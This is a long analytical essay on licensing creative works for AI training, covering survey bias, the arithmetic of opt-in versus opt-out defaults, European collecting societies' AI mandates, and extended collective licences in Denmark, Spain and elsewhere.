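The remaining 1.5% chose none of these. Another 1,400 or so replies came by email.

More than 3,000 replies used templates that campaigning organisations had written. Even if all of them had come through the online survey and backed compulsory licensing, removing them would still leave about 83% in favour.

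The bigger problem is that people chose whether to reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all creators want compulsory licensing and half don't much mind. If 8% of the first group and 1% of the second reply, 89% of the replies favour licensing. Doubling both reply rates would leave that share unchanged. The government said that the result partly reflected the large response from creators and the creative industries, and that most technology companies preferred an exception.

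A consultation collects arguments and shows who feels strongly. In March, the UK government said in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward, citing the strong views in the consultation and gaps in the evidence. But the consultation's 88% support for compulsory licensing is misleading if read as a poll. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) described it as "overwhelming support for a licensing-based approach" while preparing its own opt-in training licence. A novelist who wants to be paid and a novelist who would refuse every offer would both have chosen that option, since compulsory licensing gives each of them what they want, so the figure doesn't show how many would sign a licence.

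### The people nobody asks

Almost every survey here went out through a membership list, so it left out non-members. This is a problem for any scheme that wants to cover them. The answers from SGAE's members, for example, may not represent composers who never joined. Such a composer may have stayed out because she earns too little from royalties to bother, or because she dislikes collecting societies. The first reason suggests that she cares less about payment than members do, and the second that she would be harder to sign up.

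Forum users are missing from these surveys, although their posts are the cheapest text to collect and the least likely to earn anyone money. The most similar group studied is fan-fiction writers. Gero and colleagues interviewed some, and the team behind *FicSim* (2025), a dataset of long fan stories, wrote to each author through the website Archive of Our Own. The site already allowed academics to collect information about its stories, but the researchers asked anyway and let authors withdraw at any time. This shows that asking hobbyists can work for a small dataset, but not what the people who never replied would have wanted.

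Foreign authors barely appear in this research either. In the ALCS survey, 19% of writers lived outside Britain, but they had dealings with a British society. All of Gero's interviewees were North American. No comparable survey covers authors in places like Nairobi or Jakarta whose books were used to train an American model.

A developer could do much better than any of these organisations by drawing 1,000 documents at random from its own training data, tracing the authors, showing them an actual offer and paying them for answering. Finding and contacting the authors would cost $60,000 at the earlier rough estimate of $60 per person. Many would be impossible to trace, but the developer could at least report how many.

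### The arithmetic of defaults

Suppose 40% of contributors would refuse a licence if they understood it and 60% would accept, but only 10% of each group act on a notice, while the rest ignore it or never see it. These numbers are invented, though a 40% refusal rate is well within the range of the surveys.

Of every 100 contributors, 60 are willing to be included in the licence and 40 are not. Under opt-out, 4 of the 40 refusers get out and the other 36 are wrongly included, so the licence matches the wishes of 64 people. Under opt-in, 6 of the 60 willing people sign up and the other 54 are wrongly left out, so it matches the wishes of 46.

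Counting people this way gives equal weight to wrongly including someone and wrongly leaving someone out, although wrong inclusion is harder to undo, as it was for the photographers. On the other hand, a willing person who is left out might miss a large payment, such as $5,000 rather than $10 a book. An academic who wants her ideas in the model also loses that chance, which can't be measured in money.

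Let *w* be how many times worse it is to include a refuser than to leave out a willing person. Opt-out does less harm when 36 × *w* is less than 54, which means *w* is below 1.5. If you think wrongful inclusion is twice as bad, opt-in does less harm, even though it makes more mistakes.

The result changes if one group acts more often than the other:

| Refusers who act | Willing people who act | Wrongly included under opt-out | Wrongly left out under opt-in | Opt-in does less harm if *w* is above |
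|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 36 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 54 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10% | 4 | 54 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 36 | 30 | 0.83 |

Refusers may well act more often, since many of them feel strongly. If nine in ten opted out, opt-out would be hard to criticise on accuracy. But they can only opt out if they know their work is being used, and 77% of the writers who answered the ALCS survey did not know whether anyone had trained a model on theirs. Under opt-in, if a decent payment persuades half of the willing people to sign up, there are fewer mistakes than under opt-out even before any weighting.

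If willing and unwilling contributors act on their preferences at the same rate, the threshold is the number of willing people divided by the number of refusers, so it depends heavily on which survey is used. Leaving aside the unsure, the British writers' answers on a training licence put it at 2.8, meaning opt-in would do less harm only if including an unwilling author were more than 2.8 times as bad as leaving out a willing one. The Australian answers put it at about 0.27, so opt-in would do less harm unless leaving out a willing author were nearly four times as bad as including an unwilling one.

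Opt-out rates are therefore weak evidence of consent. In the first row of the table, only 4% of contributors opt out, so a society could truthfully announce that 96% had stayed in, even though 40% of all contributors would have refused. A society that keeps a percentage of licence income also earns more when contributors don't read its notices.

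## Can a collecting society license its members' works for AI?

Collecting societies license uses that are too numerous and too small for separate contracts. A café owner can't write to every songwriter whose music comes over the radio, so a music society sells her one licence and divides the money among its members. Training a model on millions of works seems to pose the same problem on a larger scale. But a society can license training only if its members have given it that right, and many joined long before anyone wanted such a licence.

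Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The new copyright directive* (2019) explains how EU law defines collecting societies. Under the 2014 directive on collective management, a society must be authorized by law or contract to manage copyright for more than one rights holder. It must also belong to its members, be non-profit, or both.

### How a society works

A rights holder first signs a mandate listing the rights the society may license. The society then sets a tariff, a standard price for each kind of use. The directive requires tariffs to be reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use, and the society must apply objective criteria to all its customers. A customer who pays gets a licence to the society's catalogue without having to find out who made each work. The society deducts its costs and distributes the rest to its members.

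VG Bild-Kunst, which represents German artists, photographers, designers and film-makers, had 71,636 members at the end of 2024. It took in €66.1 million that year and spent €8.9 million, or 13.5%, on administration, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2024*. Interest on its funds reduced the effective cost to 8.2%.

A collecting society can easily distribute money when a museum prints a painting in a catalogue, because the society knows whom to pay. Distribution is much harder when millions of people make private copies that nobody records, so societies rely on proxies. For copies of newspapers and magazines, VG Bild-Kunst uses the fees its members have earned. According to its *Protokolle der Berufsgruppenversammlungen* (2025), the minutes of its April 2025 members' meetings, photographers get one point for each euro of usage fees they report from press publishers, and their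 points determine their share of the money.

Training resembles private copying, since a finished model doesn't record how much it learned from each picture. If a society divided AI money by points like these, a professional who sells to magazines would do well, while a hobbyist with 50,000 pictures in the training data might get almost nothing because she has never invoiced a publisher.

The sums per person could also be small. Urban Pappi, who runs VG Bild-Kunst, told the April meeting that media companies' AI deals had brought in about €1 a picture. At that price, after costs at the 2024 rate, a photographer with 500 pictures would receive about €430 and someone with four would receive about €3.50. The meeting also backed a rule that, for royalties from abroad, the society stops searching for the owner of any sum below €5 and gives the money to cultural funding.

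### Does an old mandate cover training?

Article 5 of the 2014 directive lets rights holders choose a society and the rights they hand over to it. They must consent specifically to each right, category of rights or type of work, and the society needs documentary evidence of that consent. They can withdraw a right on no more than six months' notice, although the society may delay the withdrawal until the end of its financial year. Article 4 requires a society to act in the best interests of the rights holders it represents.

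A society with an old mandate can argue that it already covers AI training. Training involves reproduction, as Szpunar accepts in his opinion on Google's chatbot, and many members handed over reproduction rights long ago. The directive requires consent for each right or category of rights, and doesn't mention separate consent for each new technology. On this reading, a songwriter who gave a society control over all copying of her songs in 1995 also gave it control over copying by AI developers. The argument is strongest for music societies, which often take over a songwriter's rights in her whole catalogue.

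Mandates that list particular uses are a weak basis for licensing AI training. A writer who authorised photocopying in offices hasn't authorised training, and neither did the photographers whose 2009 mandates covered newspapers and schoolbooks. German copyright law also requires unclear grants of rights to be read narrowly, according to the purpose of the contract. Even where an old grant is broad enough, the agency rules take into account what a member would now want, and surveys find that writers and artists disagree sharply about that.

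Several societies have acted as though they needed a new mandate. VG Wort, the German society for writers and publishers, added a right for AI to the 36 numbered rights already in its contract. VG Bild-Kunst also drafted new clauses. The British Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) asked rights holders to opt in.

| Society | How it obtains AI rights | A member who does nothing is | Who could buy a licence |
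|---|---|---|---|
| VG Wort | Members' vote, then a letter to everyone with a contract | In | Companies and public authorities, for internal use |
| VG Bild-Kunst | Members' vote, then each member's agreement | Out | The same, and possibly AI developers |
| CLA | An invitation to opt in | Out | AI developers |

### VG Wort

VG Wort's members approved the new right on 1 June 2024. In total, 521 members voted in person, online or through a representative (VG Wort, 2024). The society manages rights for more than 325,000 authors and 10,000 publishers, so there was about one vote for every 640 of them. Low turnout only partly explains this, because having a contract with VG Wort doesn't by itself make someone a voting member.

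The vote changed the standard contract, but VG Wort still needed each author's agreement to change existing contracts. It finished sending out notices of the changes on 14 October 2024. VG Wort (2024) told authors and publishers that it would treat six weeks of silence as agreement, and that objections had to arrive by post or email by 29 November. The 2021 version of the contract already included this procedure, so the society didn't create it for AI.

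This right allows companies and public authorities to use works they have lawfully acquired to develop, train and run AI systems for their own staff. They generally can't pass the output to customers, but they can include it in applications to regulators, such as for product approval. VG Wort can't sell the right to software companies that provide AI services to others. Authors and publishers decide whether to license their works to those companies, and they can still license them to employers themselves.

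The clause also goes beyond simple permission in two ways. A company may keep using a system it built under the licence after the licence ends. Authors also give up any copyright claims against VG Wort's licensees for using outside AI systems internally, even if the system's maker trained it on their work without consent. Suppose an insurance company with a VG Wort licence gives its staff a chatbot whose developer copied a novelist's books. She can't sue the insurer for using it in-house, but the waiver doesn't protect the developer.

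VG Wort's procedure does well on most of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. VG Wort wrote to the people affected, gave them a deadline and accepted objections by email. Its notice did not threaten objectors with the loss of their other income. This is far better than an announcement on a website. The procedure is weakest on knowledge, because VG Wort can prove that it sent the letter but not that an author read it.

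An author who ignores a letter about a new licence might be willing to accept extra money, but her silence is weak evidence that she has chosen to give up legal claims she may not know she has. It is also debatable whether the procedure produces the specific, documented consent that the directive requires. In the procedure's favour, authors agreed in their contracts to a rule about silence. They can also still withdraw individual rights at the end of a calendar year with six months' notice, though this wouldn't affect a system that a company has already built.

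### VG Bild-Kunst

VG Bild-Kunst's board put several AI motions to the general meeting on 13 July 2024, including one to let the society declare rights reservations for members and another to let it license their works for training. The board argued for the training licence in its motion for film-makers, *Rechteeinräumung zum Training großer Sprachmodelle (KI)* (2024). It said that publishers, agencies and producers were already writing AI rights into their contracts, and doubted that many creators could stop them. It argued that collective management would improve members' chances of at least some payment and let them share the cost of enforcing their rights.

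That argument depends on who would otherwise control the rights. A freelance photographer who needs the next commission may have little choice about signing a client's contract. If she has already given her AI rights to the society, she can at least say that they aren't hers to sell. But the society then controls those rights instead of the client, so she needs some confidence in how it will use them.

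The motion was also very broad, covering commercial and non-commercial training and the right to offer the trained models to others. The board thought a training licence would make sense only if it also covered outsiders, because the society would otherwise have to give the buyer a list of all the works included. Members who objected could refuse the change to their own contracts or withdraw the rights later.

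The annual report describes the debate as quite controversial and gives the result but not the vote count. The society added the training right to all its contracts with authors, but the transfer takes effect only if the individual author agrees. Only 156 members had registered for the society's online voting and livestream.

Pappi told the April 2025 meeting that members who don't sign the new contract stay on their old terms. Those who want the other changes can sign and strike out the clauses on AI. So members, unlike the photographers, can refuse AI training without giving up other income.

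Pappi distinguished two licences in the new contract. The small one, like VG Wort's, covers training and use inside a single company. The large one would cover AI developers, but none had asked for it. If one did, he said, the society would have to offer creators an opt-in database so they could decide freely whether to make their works available. This is a stricter safeguard than the board's 2024 plan, which would have included creators unless they opted out.

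Of the two German schemes, VG Bild-Kunst's has the better claim to legitimacy, but VG Wort's has a catalogue it can license straight away. A society that waits for signatures may end up with a catalogue too small to interest buyers.

### The CLA and STIM

The CLA licenses copying by British workplaces, schools and universities. Writers normally join ALCS instead of dealing with the CLA directly, and publishers give their mandates to a separate body, Publishers' Licensing Services. In April 2025, the CLA and both of these bodies announced a CLA licence for training generative AI.

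Opt-in suits this arrangement because the CLA is two steps away from the writers and has less basis for guessing their wishes. With opt-in, the CLA also has to persuade rights holders to join before it has much to sell. A book can need consent from both its author and its publisher.

Sweden's music society, STIM, launched a licence for AI music companies in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make AI-generated songs. Payment includes a share of the service's revenue, and STIM requires technology that tries to trace which songs influenced an output. If the tracing works, it would be a better way to distribute the money than dividing it by past earnings. But it has to measure a song's influence on the output, which can differ from its resemblance to the output.

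A STIM licence covers compositions, so developers who train on audio also need permission from whoever owns the recordings. Songfox, which bought a licence, is a small company built around licensed music. Its purchase shows that a society can sell an AI licence, but not that the developers of the largest models will buy one.

### Why there are so few buyers

In January 2025 the Polish presidency of the Council of the EU sent member states a questionnaire about collecting societies. Twenty-four replied, many attaching answers from their national societies. The Council's summary of the replies, *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025), reports that licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Most existing deals covered specific situations, such as creating a posthumous work with the rights holders' consent or helping to develop scripts.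 Some societies licensed press articles for training.

Most respondents said that developers were reluctant to negotiate. Developers relied on the text-and-data-mining exception, argued that European copyright didn't apply to their training, or denied using the works. They also treated their datasets as trade secrets, so societies couldn't check whether the works had been used. Many of these replies came from societies that want to sell licences, so this is one side's account, but it fits OpenAI's position on training abroad in the Delhi case.

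The societies had no agreed way to set a price either. Suggestions included a share of developers' net revenue, for example 30%, and an estimate of the income that creators lose to AI, while some societies wanted flat rates. The directive's test of economic value is hard to apply because one novel may add very little to a model, even though a million novels add a lot. The best economic argument for collective licensing is probably that a society can bargain over the million novels together, which no single novelist can do.

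In the questionnaire, many societies wanted extended collective licences or something similar, while other rights holders strongly opposed them and preferred to license individually. Film and record producers often want to sell whole catalogues themselves, sometimes including the performers' rights. A performers' society may then have no right to license its members' performances, even if the members are willing.

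### Refusing for everyone

A society can also refuse on its members' behalf. SACEM, the French music society, declared a rights reservation for its whole repertoire in October 2023. Members who say nothing have their works kept out of training, which is the opposite of the default in VG Wort's letter. The reservation also binds members who would like their songs in a model, though they may never have chosen to refuse.

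A collecting society has a stronger case for reserving its members' rights on their behalf than for licensing their works, because a wrongful refusal is easier to reverse than a wrongful licence. But it still needs a mandate to reserve those rights, since the right to do so belongs to the rights holder.

The Council's respondents disagreed about who can license works for AI. Some larger societies had reserved rights for their members and told developers so, while smaller ones said they had no mandate on AI matters. In one country, the intellectual property office regarded AI licensing as purely a matter between rights holders and developers. Respondents found the question particularly confusing where producers and performers both have rights in the same recording.

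A reservation can also fail for technical reasons. Societies that declare one usually do so on their own websites in ordinary language, which may not count as machine-readable. Developers collect music from recordings around the web that the societies don't control and can't label.

Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, reports that some Danish organisations, including the music society Koda, advise rights holders to reserve their rights themselves. This removes the doubt about whether the organisation has authority to do it for them, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't follow the advice. Songwriters, like ANI, also can't set opt-out signals on other people's sites.

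Reserving rights also lets a society sell licences. VG Bild-Kunst's *Erklärung des Rechtevorbehalts für kommerzielles TDM* (2024), the motion on reservations for visual artists, states that developers need a licence for text and data mining once the society has declared a reservation. The board thought only collective licences would be practical, so the motion transferred both the power to reserve rights and the power to license them.

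For an artist who wants payment, it makes sense to give the society both the power to reserve her rights and the power to license them. But an artist who never wants her work in a model would have to let the society license it to get help refusing. Splitting the clause in two would solve this, since a society can declare a reservation without having the power to lift it.

### Selling what the law may already allow

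If the text-and-data-mining exception already allows a use for free, may a collecting society charge for it? Still (2026), a senior legal adviser at a finance ministry and the Finnish editor of the journal *Lov & Data*, examines this question for the Nordic societies in *Licensing works for AI*. She considers whether their current practice follows EU law, without judging whether that law is a good one.

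According to Still, it is fairly clear that an AI service needs permission to include protected material in its output, and that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers. The difficulty comes when a society licenses both kinds of use. She argues that the 2014 directive requires societies to license responsibly. Article 16, for instance, requires societies and their customers to negotiate in good faith and to give each other all necessary information.

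Five Nordic music societies, including Sweden's Stim, Denmark's Koda and Finland's Teosto, adopted joint principles for licensing AI in April 2025. Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025) lists three stages that need a licence: training a model, providing an AI service and using the output. Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI* applies the same principle to developing and commercialising any AI model or built-in tool. It counts text and data mining as part of the training stage, with the qualification "if and to the extent it applies".

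Suppose a society offers a developer 200,000 songs at €2 each, but only 80,000 carry a valid reservation. If the exception covers training, €240,000 of the €400,000 buys permission the developer already had. The society could still justify part of that sum if the licence included clean files, rights in the output or protection from lawsuits, but it should then price those benefits and tell the developer what it is paying for.

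The societies' strongest reply is that nobody yet knows how far the exception reaches. Szpunar's opinion favours the developers. He rejected the arguments that the exception should be read more narrowly because free training would conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm rights holders. Until the Court of Justice of the European Union rules, a cautious developer can buy a licence to avoid the risk that the exception does not cover its training. Societies can properly sell such a licence if both sides understand its purpose.

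If the Court follows Szpunar, societies' licences for training will depend heavily on valid reservations. A society that relied on vague notices could lose much of what it sells, along with the income it has promised members. VG Wort's clause avoids part of this problem because it covers only uses that go beyond the statutory exceptions. But the clause doesn't specify where that line falls, and a company that buys a licence to be safe may be paying for something it could do for free.

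### Who the members are

Even a perfect mandate covers only the people who signed it. ALCS has over 130,000 members, and one distribution in autumn 2026 paid 31,569 of them, or about 24%. The others may have been paid at another time of year or may have been owed nothing. Members who are rarely paid have less reason to open the society's letters, which is how they would learn about an AI licence.

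The membership figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of the profession a society can speak for. It includes academics who joined to collect photocopying money for a few articles and people who have stopped writing. It also leaves out the people the surveys missed, so a developer could buy a licence covering every ALCS member and still lack permission from most of the people whose English prose it trains on.

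## Can a collective licence bind creators who never joined?

A contract between a collecting society and an AI developer can't by itself bind a writer who signed nothing, but a law can extend the society's licence to non-members who hold rights in the same kind of work, unless they opt out. Several European countries allow these extended collective licences. The idea arose from a problem in radio more than sixty years ago.

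### Songs on the radio

Before 1960, public broadcasters in the Nordic countries had contracts with their national music societies but also played songs by people who had never joined, because tracing those people and signing a deal with each would have cost too much. The societies promised to cover any damages that outsiders claimed, but the broadcasters were still infringing copyright and risked criminal penalties (Axhamn, 2025, *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*).

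The broadcasters asked for a compulsory licence, which authors couldn't have refused. Authors' organisations rejected that, and legislators chose an idea that lawyers usually credit to the Swedish professor Svante Bergström. Once a broadcaster had a contract with a representative society, it could also broadcast similar works by authors who weren't members. Those authors had a right to payment and could forbid the use. The broadcaster also couldn't use a work if it had special reason to think the author would object.

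In 1980 Sweden applied the model to photocopying in schools. Nobody could record which pages teachers copied, so schools paid a lump sum and the society divided it by its own rules. Legislators therefore required the society to treat non-members like members, and let a non-member claim individual payment if she could prove how much of her work schools had copied. They kept the right to opt out but dropped the duty not to use a work if its creator seemed likely to object. Denmark in 2008 and Sweden in 2013 added general provisions that let a society and a user define a new use themselves without waiting for parliament.

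This kind of licence suited radio better than it suits AI training. A songwriter who never joined might hear her song on the air, and if she forbade its use, the station could stop playing it the next day. A novelist has no comparable way to notice that a language model was trained on her book.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to have such schemes but doesn't oblige them to. Under the text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a scheme works like this:

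1. A society with mandates from its members agrees a licence with a user.
2. National law extends that licence to outsiders' works, but only for use on that country's territory.
3. The use must fall in a well-defined area where getting permission one by one is typically so burdensome that a deal is unlikely.
4. The society must be "sufficiently representative" of rights holders in that type of work and of the rights it is licensing.
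5. All rights holders must receive equal treatment, including on the licence terms.
6. Publicity must start a reasonable time before anyone uses the works.
7. Outsiders must be able to exclude their works easily, effectively and at any time.

The strictness of the third condition depends on which deal has to be unlikely. When Spain's government tried to use Article 12 for AI in 2024, it reasoned that a developer needs a licence covering every affected rights holder. On that reading, almost any large training set meets the condition, because nobody can sign up every rights holder. A stricter reading would distinguish between types of work, and forum replies would meet the condition far more easily than published novels.

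A collective licence can cover creators who never joined the society only if they are similar to its members. Forum users, unlike novelists, have no collecting society, so no society could sell a licence for their posts, for which individual permission is hardest to get.

### Representative of whom?

A society that licenses the work of creators who never joined has to rely on evidence that similar creators did. Guibault and Schroff (2018), writing about licences for libraries to use books no longer on sale, argue that an extended licence's legitimacy depends crucially on how representative the society is. The directive sets no figure for this. In Sweden, according to Axhamn, a society must represent a majority of authors whose works are used in the country in the relevant field. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, said in comments published by Kluwer Copyright Blog (2020)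 that the law shouldn't require a majority of rights holders to be members. Vázquez Esteban (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y licencias colectivas ampliadas de derechos de autor*, calls the representativeness requirement highly imprecise.

Whether a society looks representative can depend on who is counted. Suppose a country has 8,000 novelists and 6,000 of them, or 75%, belong to its writers' society. But under the directive, representativeness is based on mandates for the rights in the licence. If only 1,500 members have signed a mandate that covers AI training, the society represents 19% of the country's novelists. The developer's training data may include books by 200,000 novelists, most of them foreign, and 1,500 is less than 1% of that number.

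The last of these figures seems to be the relevant one under the Swedish test, since a developer that trains in Sweden uses every book in its collection there. Music societies can pass a test like that because they license each other's catalogues across borders. A writers' society would need similar agreements with foreign societies, which would need mandates for AI training from their own members.

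It is much easier for a society to appear representative if it counts members' silence as agreement, as VG Wort does, than if it requires each member to agree, as VG Bild-Kunst does. Under VG Wort's method, a creator who never joined could be bound by a licence because she didn't answer a notice, even if the society's claim to be representative also rested on members' silence.

The applicant society also supplies much of the evidence that it is representative. In a July 2026 decision, Denmark's culture ministry noted that the society had given its own account of its representativeness (Kulturministeriet, 2026). Spain planned to have its culture ministry issue a certificate after considering the size of a society's catalogue, its membership and whether other societies managed the same rights. Spain's ministry had also described AI as potentially strategic for the country, which gave it a reason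 to accept weak evidence.

### Two writers and a French decree

In 2012 France passed a law to bring back, in digital form, books published there before 2001 that publishers no longer sold. The national library listed the books in a public database, and if neither the author nor the publisher objected within six months, an approved society could license digital editions for payment. The culture minister had to launch a six-month campaign with flyers in the national press and banners on news websites.

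Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree that put the law into effect. That court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Soulier and Doke* (2016).

The judges accepted that an author's consent can be implicit, but held that every author must actually learn of the planned use and how to stop it. Otherwise she can't take a position, and her implied consent is "purely hypothetical". They found no evidence that the French scheme ensured authors were "actually and individually informed". They also saw no reason to presume that every author of a forgotten book wanted it revived.

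To withdraw her book from the scheme after the six months, an author needed either her publisher's agreement or proof that she alone held the rights. The judges rejected both conditions, citing the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which bars countries from making the exercise of copyright depend on formalities.

France argued that the scheme had cultural value, but the judges replied that this couldn't justify a departure from authors' protection that the EU legislature hadn't provided for. The legislature provided for one in 2019, in Article 12. According to Axhamn, Sweden and some other countries had proposed the article, partly to settle doubts the ruling had raised about their own schemes. Article 12 makes publicity sufficient "without the need to inform each rightholder individually". Axhamn, drawing on a Swedish government bill, thinks that information on the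 society's website should generally be enough.

A licence that meets Article 12 can lawfully cover an author who has never heard of it. On the Court's reasoning, her consent is still hypothetical even though the law has changed, and the licence binds her because a legislature decided that it should. Like a tax, the licence needs a justification other than consent. The right to opt out makes it easier to defend, provided that people know they have that right.

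### Denmark's licence for AI at work

Foged reports that the Danish culture ministry approved its first extended licence involving AI on 8 December 2025. Tekst & Node, a society that licenses texts, had applied for it eight weeks earlier, on 14 October, according to the decision, Kulturministeriet's *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretsloven § 50* (2025).

The approval covers additions to two existing licences, one for primary schools and one for workplaces. Schools may use literary works in AI tools for teaching and administration, and companies and institutions may use them in internal AI tools. An insurer's staff could put a book by a writer who never joined into the company's assistant. The licence doesn't allow a developer to train a general-purpose model on the book.

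This licence is close to the photocopying licences that came before it, because each use is small and stays inside an organisation, and the society already collects from these customers. Where the tool reads a text only when someone asks about it, an author who withdraws can stop any further use. The ministry has also kept generative AI out of at least one other licence. The agreement it approved in July 2026 for putting a list of literary works on lex.dk, a public knowledge site for schools and students, ruled out copying or storing the works for use with generative AI.

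### Spain's licence for general-purpose models

On 19 November 2024, Spain's government presented a much larger scheme in a draft decree meant to balance technological progress with the protection of rights holders (Bustamante, 2025, *Draft royal decree regulating the granting of extended collective licences*). The draft, *Proyecto de Real Decreto por el que se regula la concesión* (2024), would have let collecting societies license every type of protected work for developing general-purpose AI models.

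A society would first have had to apply for the certificate of representativeness, explaining why it thought individual deals were impractical and how it planned to share the money. Within five working days of receiving the certificate, it would have had to publish a notice in the official state gazette that named the developer, gave the dates and territory, and explained how to claim a share and how to object. After at least ten working days of publicity, it could have signed a licence lasting up to three years.

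Outsiders could object at any time through a simple form. The society then had ten working days to tell the developer, and the licence would stop covering that author's works within the same period. The developer had up to ten working days after receiving this notice to exclude the works, so the whole process could take about four weeks. Developers also had to explain the procedure on their own websites.

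France gave authors six months to object but lost at the EU's Court of Justice, partly because it didn't make sure that individual authors knew about the scheme. Spain's minimum notice was two weeks. Article 12 made the lack of individual notice easier to defend, but two weeks is a very short "reasonable period" for someone who doesn't know the scheme exists.

The ministry justified the plan by predicting that many rights holders would reserve their rights, which would hold back Spanish AI. It also assumed, without citing a survey, that many of them would be glad to license their works. The Spanish writers' survey from the same year found respondents split almost evenly on licensing, even for payment.

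The consultation closed on 10 December 2024, three weeks after the draft appeared. Stage directors, book translators, illustrators and audiovisual groups joined a campaign under the slogan #ASÍNO, or "not like this". *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree* (Bustamante, 2025) reports that the strongest critics feared the decree would let technology companies legalise past copying. None of the decree's seven articles mentions past copying, though a developer with a licence might have found it easier to defend a model it had already trained. A trade union federation rejected the whole draft, calling it an expropriation of copyright. Most of the audiovisual sector thought the right to opt out was inadequate.

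The digital rights group Xnet objected from the other side, asking for less paperwork, clearer wording, and fair prices for non-profit and open-source developers. Bustamante names SGAE, the music society, as the decree's only backer, although SGAE also asked for stronger protection of authors. SGAE could have applied to sell the licences, so its support is weak evidence of what creators who never joined wanted.

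The minister suspended the decree on 29 January 2025 to start talks with the cultural sector. The International Publishers Association, whose Spanish member had taken part in the consultation, attributes the withdrawal to a lack of consensus. Critics had also demanded that companies withdraw illegally trained models and pay for past use. A licence for future training could not have met either demand.

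### Norway, Sweden, Germany and Britain

Kopinor, the Norwegian society for copying rights, signed an agreement with the National Library to cover the training of Norwegian language models (Kopinor, 2026). The agreement is for national models and isn't open to any developer that wants to pay. Kopinor acted for the members of 23 organisations, including writers, publishers, journalists, photographers and composers. A novelist who belongs to none of them isn't a party to the contract, and only a law could extend it to her.

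Sweden's general provision already lets a collecting society and a user define a new area for an extended collective licence. Axhamn recommends this licensing model for AI training as a fair way to get the necessary consents.

Germany requires a collecting society to announce an extended licence on its website and let non-members opt out before granting it, as VG Bild-Kunst's *Antrag 12 Rechteeinräumung zum Training großer Sprachmodelle (KI)* (2024) explains. The society's director now plans an opt-in database for any large AI developer. This database would produce the list of works that the board had hoped to avoid, which weakens the board's practical case for including non-members.

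Britain has left the EU, so Article 12 doesn't bind it. British regulations have allowed extended licences since 2014, but the Copyright Licensing Agency chose to make its training licence opt-in.

### A novelist who never joined

Imagine a Spanish novelist who belongs to no society, and suppose that Spain had adopted its decree. A developer wants to train a commercial model in Spain on a lawfully obtained copy of her book. Assume too that the text-and-data-mining exception covers this training, as Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's highest court. She can reserve her rights against the exception, and she can opt out of the licence. These are separate steps, so there are four possible results:

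| Reserved her rights? | Opted out of the licence? | Who may train on her book | Is she paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Any developer | Not under the exception, though she might claim a share if a developer buys the licence anyway |
| No | Yes | Any developer | No |
| Yes | No | Developers that buy the licence | Yes, if she claims her share |
| Yes | Yes | Nobody, unless she agrees | Only if she makes her own deal |

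If an author does nothing to reserve her rights, the exception already lets developers use her book for free, so they have little reason to pay for a licence. *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) notes that national law can't override an exception that comes from EU law. A national licence therefore matters mainly where rights holders have made valid reservations. Spain's draft didn't limit the licence to those works, so a developer could have paid for books it was already free to use. *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL* (Kluwer Copyright Blog) criticised this overlap as unnecessary.

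She is worst off if she opts out of the licence without reserving her rights. The opt-out form she sends to the society probably isn't a reservation that every developer has to respect, though she may think it means she has refused AI training. Developers can still use her book under the exception, and she has left the only scheme that might have paid her.

If someone publicly reserves her rights but then misses the notice about the licence, her silence counts as consent, and any developer that pays the society may use her book. Critics call this a double opt-out. If 300 outsiders have reserved their rights and one in ten opts out after the notice, the licence covers 270 people who had already refused.

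An extended licence for training is useful to developers mainly because it covers people who have reserved their rights. If a reservation also counted as an opt-out from the licence, the licence would cover hardly anything beyond what the exception already allows. Whether it is fair to include these people depends on what they meant by the reservation. The licence gives those who meant "not for free" what they want, but it overrides those who meant "not at all". The signal that a crawler reads often doesn't distinguish the two, and sometimes a publisher set it without asking the author.

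The old radio rule handled this better. A broadcaster could not air a work if it had special reasons to expect an objection, and an author who reserves her rights and says why gives a developer about as good a reason as it could have. Rights holders could also use a single register to state once whether developers may use their works free, only for payment, or never. The European Commission is exploring a central register of reservations, and in March 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission to have the EU's intellectual property office manage reservations.

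Her reservation and opt-out also have limits. Non-profit research organisations could train on the book in all four cases under their own exception. The Spanish licence would have covered only use in Spain, so a developer that trained in Texas would not have needed it.

### Are outsiders better off?

Screenrights, an Australian collecting society for film and television, wants its government to adopt extended licensing for AI. Its paper *Extended Collective Licensing* argues that small creators could be paid for uses they could never license alone, while anyone who wants full control could opt out. It reports that members who are open to AI licensing often lack the resources or ability to arrange it. Screenrights has an interest in selling such licences, but many creators do lack the means to negotiate with a technology company. Foged notes a further advantage over the European exception.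 Rights holders who don't opt out of the exception get nothing and can't impose conditions, while those who don't opt out of the Danish licence are still entitled to a share of the money under agreed terms.

This is a good argument for creators who want to be paid, but it is weaker than it sounds for outsiders, because the society knows least about them. Spain's draft promised an equal share only to outsiders who told the society they wanted one. Suppose a licence brings in €1 million for 10,000 books, 6,000 by members and 4,000 by outsiders. Each book should earn €100 before costs. If outsiders claim for only 400 of their books and the society divides everything among the claimants, each book earns €156. Members then earn 56% more per book because outsiders didn't hear about the licence, and the members' own society is responsible for telling them.

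Treating outsiders equally on money still gives them no say in the terms, because only members elect the board. Vázquez Esteban points to a proposal from the Spanish consultation that societies let non-members help approve the rules for sharing out money. That would benefit non-members who already know about the licence.

Foreign authors are the least likely to know that a collective licence covers their work. To find out, a novelist in Nairobi whose book a developer used in Madrid would have had to see a notice in a Spanish gazette or perhaps the developer's web page. Vázquez Esteban questions whether national societies are suited to represent foreign rights holders. The right to leave, which some scholars say solves this problem, can't help authors who don't know the licence covers them.

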